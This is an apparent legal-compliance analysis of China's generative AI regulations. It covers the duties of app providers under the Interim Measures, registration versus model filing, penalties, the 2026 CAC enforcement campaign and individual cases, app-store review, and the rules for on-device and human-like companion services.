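Regulators have enforced the labelling rules against well-known products. In April 2026 the CAC announced violations by CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI, citing the Interim Measures among other rules, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). The authorities also penalised the individuals responsible (China Daily, 2026).

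### What the app company answers for

Most duties in the Interim Measures fall on the "provider", which can include a company that runs an app on somebody else's model. Article 9 gives the provider the responsibilities of a producer of online content. If a travel company's assistant generates prohibited material, for example, the company can't simply refer the regulator to the model's supplier. The provider must also sign a service agreement with registered users and protect their personal information.

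Article 11 bars providers from collecting unnecessary personal information, unlawfully keeping inputs that identify a user, or unlawfully passing inputs to others. An app that calls a model through an API normally sends its users' prompts to another company, so its privacy policy and supply contract should cover that transfer. Users can also ask to see, correct or delete their data.

Article 15 requires the company to provide a convenient complaints channel and publish its procedure and response times. Under Article 10, the company must also keep minors from becoming over-reliant on the service or addicted to it.

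Two articles are harder for an app company to comply with alone. Under Article 14, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, report it, and correct the problem through measures such as further model training. An app company can block a topic or switch off a feature, but it can't retrain a model it reaches only through an API. Article 19 requires providers to explain the training data and the workings of the algorithm during an inspection, and the supplier has most of that information. Neither article makes an exception for apps, so the supply contract needs to guarantee the supplier's help for as long as the app is running.

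Article 14 also requires the provider to respond to users' illegal activity with measures such as warnings, restricted functions or suspension, to keep records, and to report the activity.

### When the model or the product changes

The rules on changes are clearest for algorithm filing. Article 17 requires providers to update or cancel that filing when necessary. The CAC also tracks changes to filed services, and its November notice mentions a service whose details had changed. The notice doesn't describe an equivalent procedure for registered apps.

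Switching to another model supplier would make the registration inaccurate, because the company registered the app on the basis of a particular filed model and the app displays that model's name. The company should contact the provincial office before it switches. If the new model has no filing, the app would no longer meet the CAC's criterion for registration. Fine-tuning the existing model may also mean that the service has to go through model filing.

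The rule for new features is firmer. Han Kun notes that the deep synthesis rules require a provider to carry out a safety assessment when it launches a new product, app or function that meets the public-opinion test. Adding image generation to a text-only assistant could trigger this duty. It might also require a second registration, since the CAC registers functions as well as apps, but no published rule specifies when one product needs two.

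### Penalties in the Interim Measures

Under Article 21, regulators first apply the penalties in other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The article sets no fines of its own. If those laws don't cover the violation, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly and order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses, or the violation is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. Conduct that amounts to a public-order offence or a crime has its own penalties.

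For a small developer, suspension may well be the most serious of these risks, especially if the app is its only product.

### The 2026 campaign

On 30 April 2026 the CAC announced a four-month national campaign against misuse of AI applications. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) describes the first phase as governance at the source. Its targets included failure to complete filing or registration, weak safety review, data poisoning (planting false or harmful material in the data that models use) and missing labels. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) also lists "registration compliance" among the checks on large models. 朱 and 吕 confirm that the campaign covered apps that should have registered but hadn't.

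Shanghai's 2025 campaign had already targeted "unregistered AI services" as one of six types of violation, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025).

In July 2026 the CAC reported that the first phase had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. This figure covers every kind of violation, and the CAC didn't publish a separate number for missing filings or registrations. It also described the work of five provincial offices:

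- Beijing combined checks by platforms with its own patrols and technical screening, and removed a batch of apps and accounts.
- Shanghai had platforms improve their reporting channels.
- Zhejiang looked at how well models filter content and at the safety of their training data.
- Jiangsu opened a channel for public reports on five types of violation, including data poisoning and missing labels.
- Guangdong used technical patrols, manual review, site visits and formal warnings to companies.

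None of these summaries specifically mentions unregistered apps. The second phase had even less to do with registration and concentrated on false or violent content, impersonation and harm to minors. It led to action against more than 2,400 apps for harmful content, according to OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026).

### Individual cases

Published cases in which a regulator penalised an app only for failing to register are hard to find. The closest cases mostly concern safety assessments. The table combines Shanghai cases from *China TMT*, a newsletter by the law firm Bird & Bird, with cases that the Cyberspace Administration of China published on 15 September 2026.

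| Place and date published | Service | Problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shanghai, November 2025** | Three generative AI websites | Refused to correct violations | Penalties under the Interim Measures, a first for the Shanghai office |
| **Shanghai, November 2025** | Five generative AI websites, first-time offenders | Problems such as no safety assessment or a service for ghostwriting papers | No penalty; told to remove the functions and given guidance on filing |
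| **Sichuan, September 2026** | A WeChat mini-program for chat and image generation | No visible or hidden labels; no required safety assessment | Ordered offline |
| **Jiangsu, September 2026** | Two websites relaying requests to several companies' models | No required safety assessment | Warning, order to correct the problem, and action against those responsible |

The Jiangsu case is the most relevant to registration. The company offered chat and question-answering through an "API relay", which passes users' requests to other companies' models. The CAC did not say whether those models had been filed, so it is unclear whether the company could have registered. Either way, using other companies' models did not excuse the company from assessing its own service.

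Other penalties are harder to classify. Regulators in Chongqing penalised four providers under the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law, according to MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations*. The local inspection that 朱 and 吕 describe does concern an app without its own filing or registration, but they name neither the company nor the province, and they report no consequence beyond an order to correct the problem.

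Regulators may prefer to cite a missing assessment because Article 17 expressly requires one, while no article specifically covers registration. If so, a company that registers its app but never assesses it still risks enforcement.

### App stores as a second checkpoint

App stores can remove an app without any formal penalty against its developer. The removal of nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps in July 2023 was an early example, and regulators have since made more direct use of the stores. Shanghai's office had local stores remove 54 apps during its 2025 enforcement work. MLex's *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown* (2025) also gives this figure.

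Han Kun explains that, under the labelling measures, an app store reviewing an app for listing should check whether the app generates content with AI and whether it has the required labels.

Huawei went further during the 2026 campaign, adding a special review of generative AI filing and labelling to its app store, the CAC reported in July. The CAC's summary uses only the word for filing (备案), so it is unclear how Huawei treats apps that have registered. Such an app can probably show its online number along with its supplier's filing number, since it has to display this information anyway.

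App stores review apps before users can download them, which makes this check more reliable than an inspection that may never happen. But store review doesn't cover services that run on ordinary websites, such as the Jiangsu relays. Regulators have to find those themselves or rely on complaints.

### An easier route or a permit to launch

Registration spares small developers much of the work of model filing. Shanghai's treatment of the five first-time offenders suggests that at least one office would rather bring small operators into the system than punish them.

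Registration works much like a permit. Beijing's office describes registered apps as "allowed to go online and provide services", in Bird & Bird's translation, and the name "online number" implies the same. Provincial offices test the product and can reject it, and they have no statutory deadline for a decision. App stores that check for a number can keep unregistered apps off the market.

Provincial practice adds to the uncertainty. 界面 reported a batch of five registrations in Shanghai on 9 November 2026 and one of 106 in Beijing ten days later. If companies in Beijing have to wait for a batch before launching, a company's registered address could change its release date by weeks. But the announcements may lag behind the decisions, and they don't show how long each applicant waited.

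The evidence favors treating registration as a permit on the question of whether an app can safely launch without a registration number. A developer who relies on the word "may" in the CAC's notice risks removal from app stores and an order to take the service offline. The process has become easier, mainly because it requires less paperwork. Without figures on rejections and waiting times, nobody outside the provincial offices can tell how often small developers get through quickly.

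### On-device and human-like services

In 2026 the CAC began to single out two kinds of service in its model filing announcements: generative AI that runs on the phone itself, and human-like interaction, which includes AI companions. 第一财经 reported that the CAC announced seven on-device filings on 15 July, including Apple Intelligence. The CAC added three more on 23 September, including one called "YOYO Claw". The 133 new filings in the November notice include three on-device services and one human-like interaction service.

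These entries don't mean that every app of either kind must complete model filing. The developer of an app that uses a phone's built-in model could argue that the app calls a filed capability by "other means", even though it sends no request to a server. This would fit the criterion's wording. A developer whose app carries its own copy of a model is closer to a company hosting an open-weight model, so it should expect to need model filing unless its provincial office says otherwise.

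Companion apps must also follow the Interim Measures for the Management of Human-like AI Interaction Services (*人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法*), which took effect in July 2026. The measures cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual partners and AI counselling. Providers may not offer virtual intimate relationships to minors and must step in when a user threatens self-harm.

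According to Han Kun, these providers must carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the provincial cyberspace office when they launch the service or add human-like functions to an existing one. They must do the same when new technology causes a major change, or when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

A companion app built on a filed model may therefore qualify for registration, but it loses one of registration's main advantages, because the provincial office will receive a safety assessment report anyway. Ordinary customer-service bots and work assistants fall outside these rules. The travel assistant does too, unless the company gives it a personality and encourages users to come back for emotional support.
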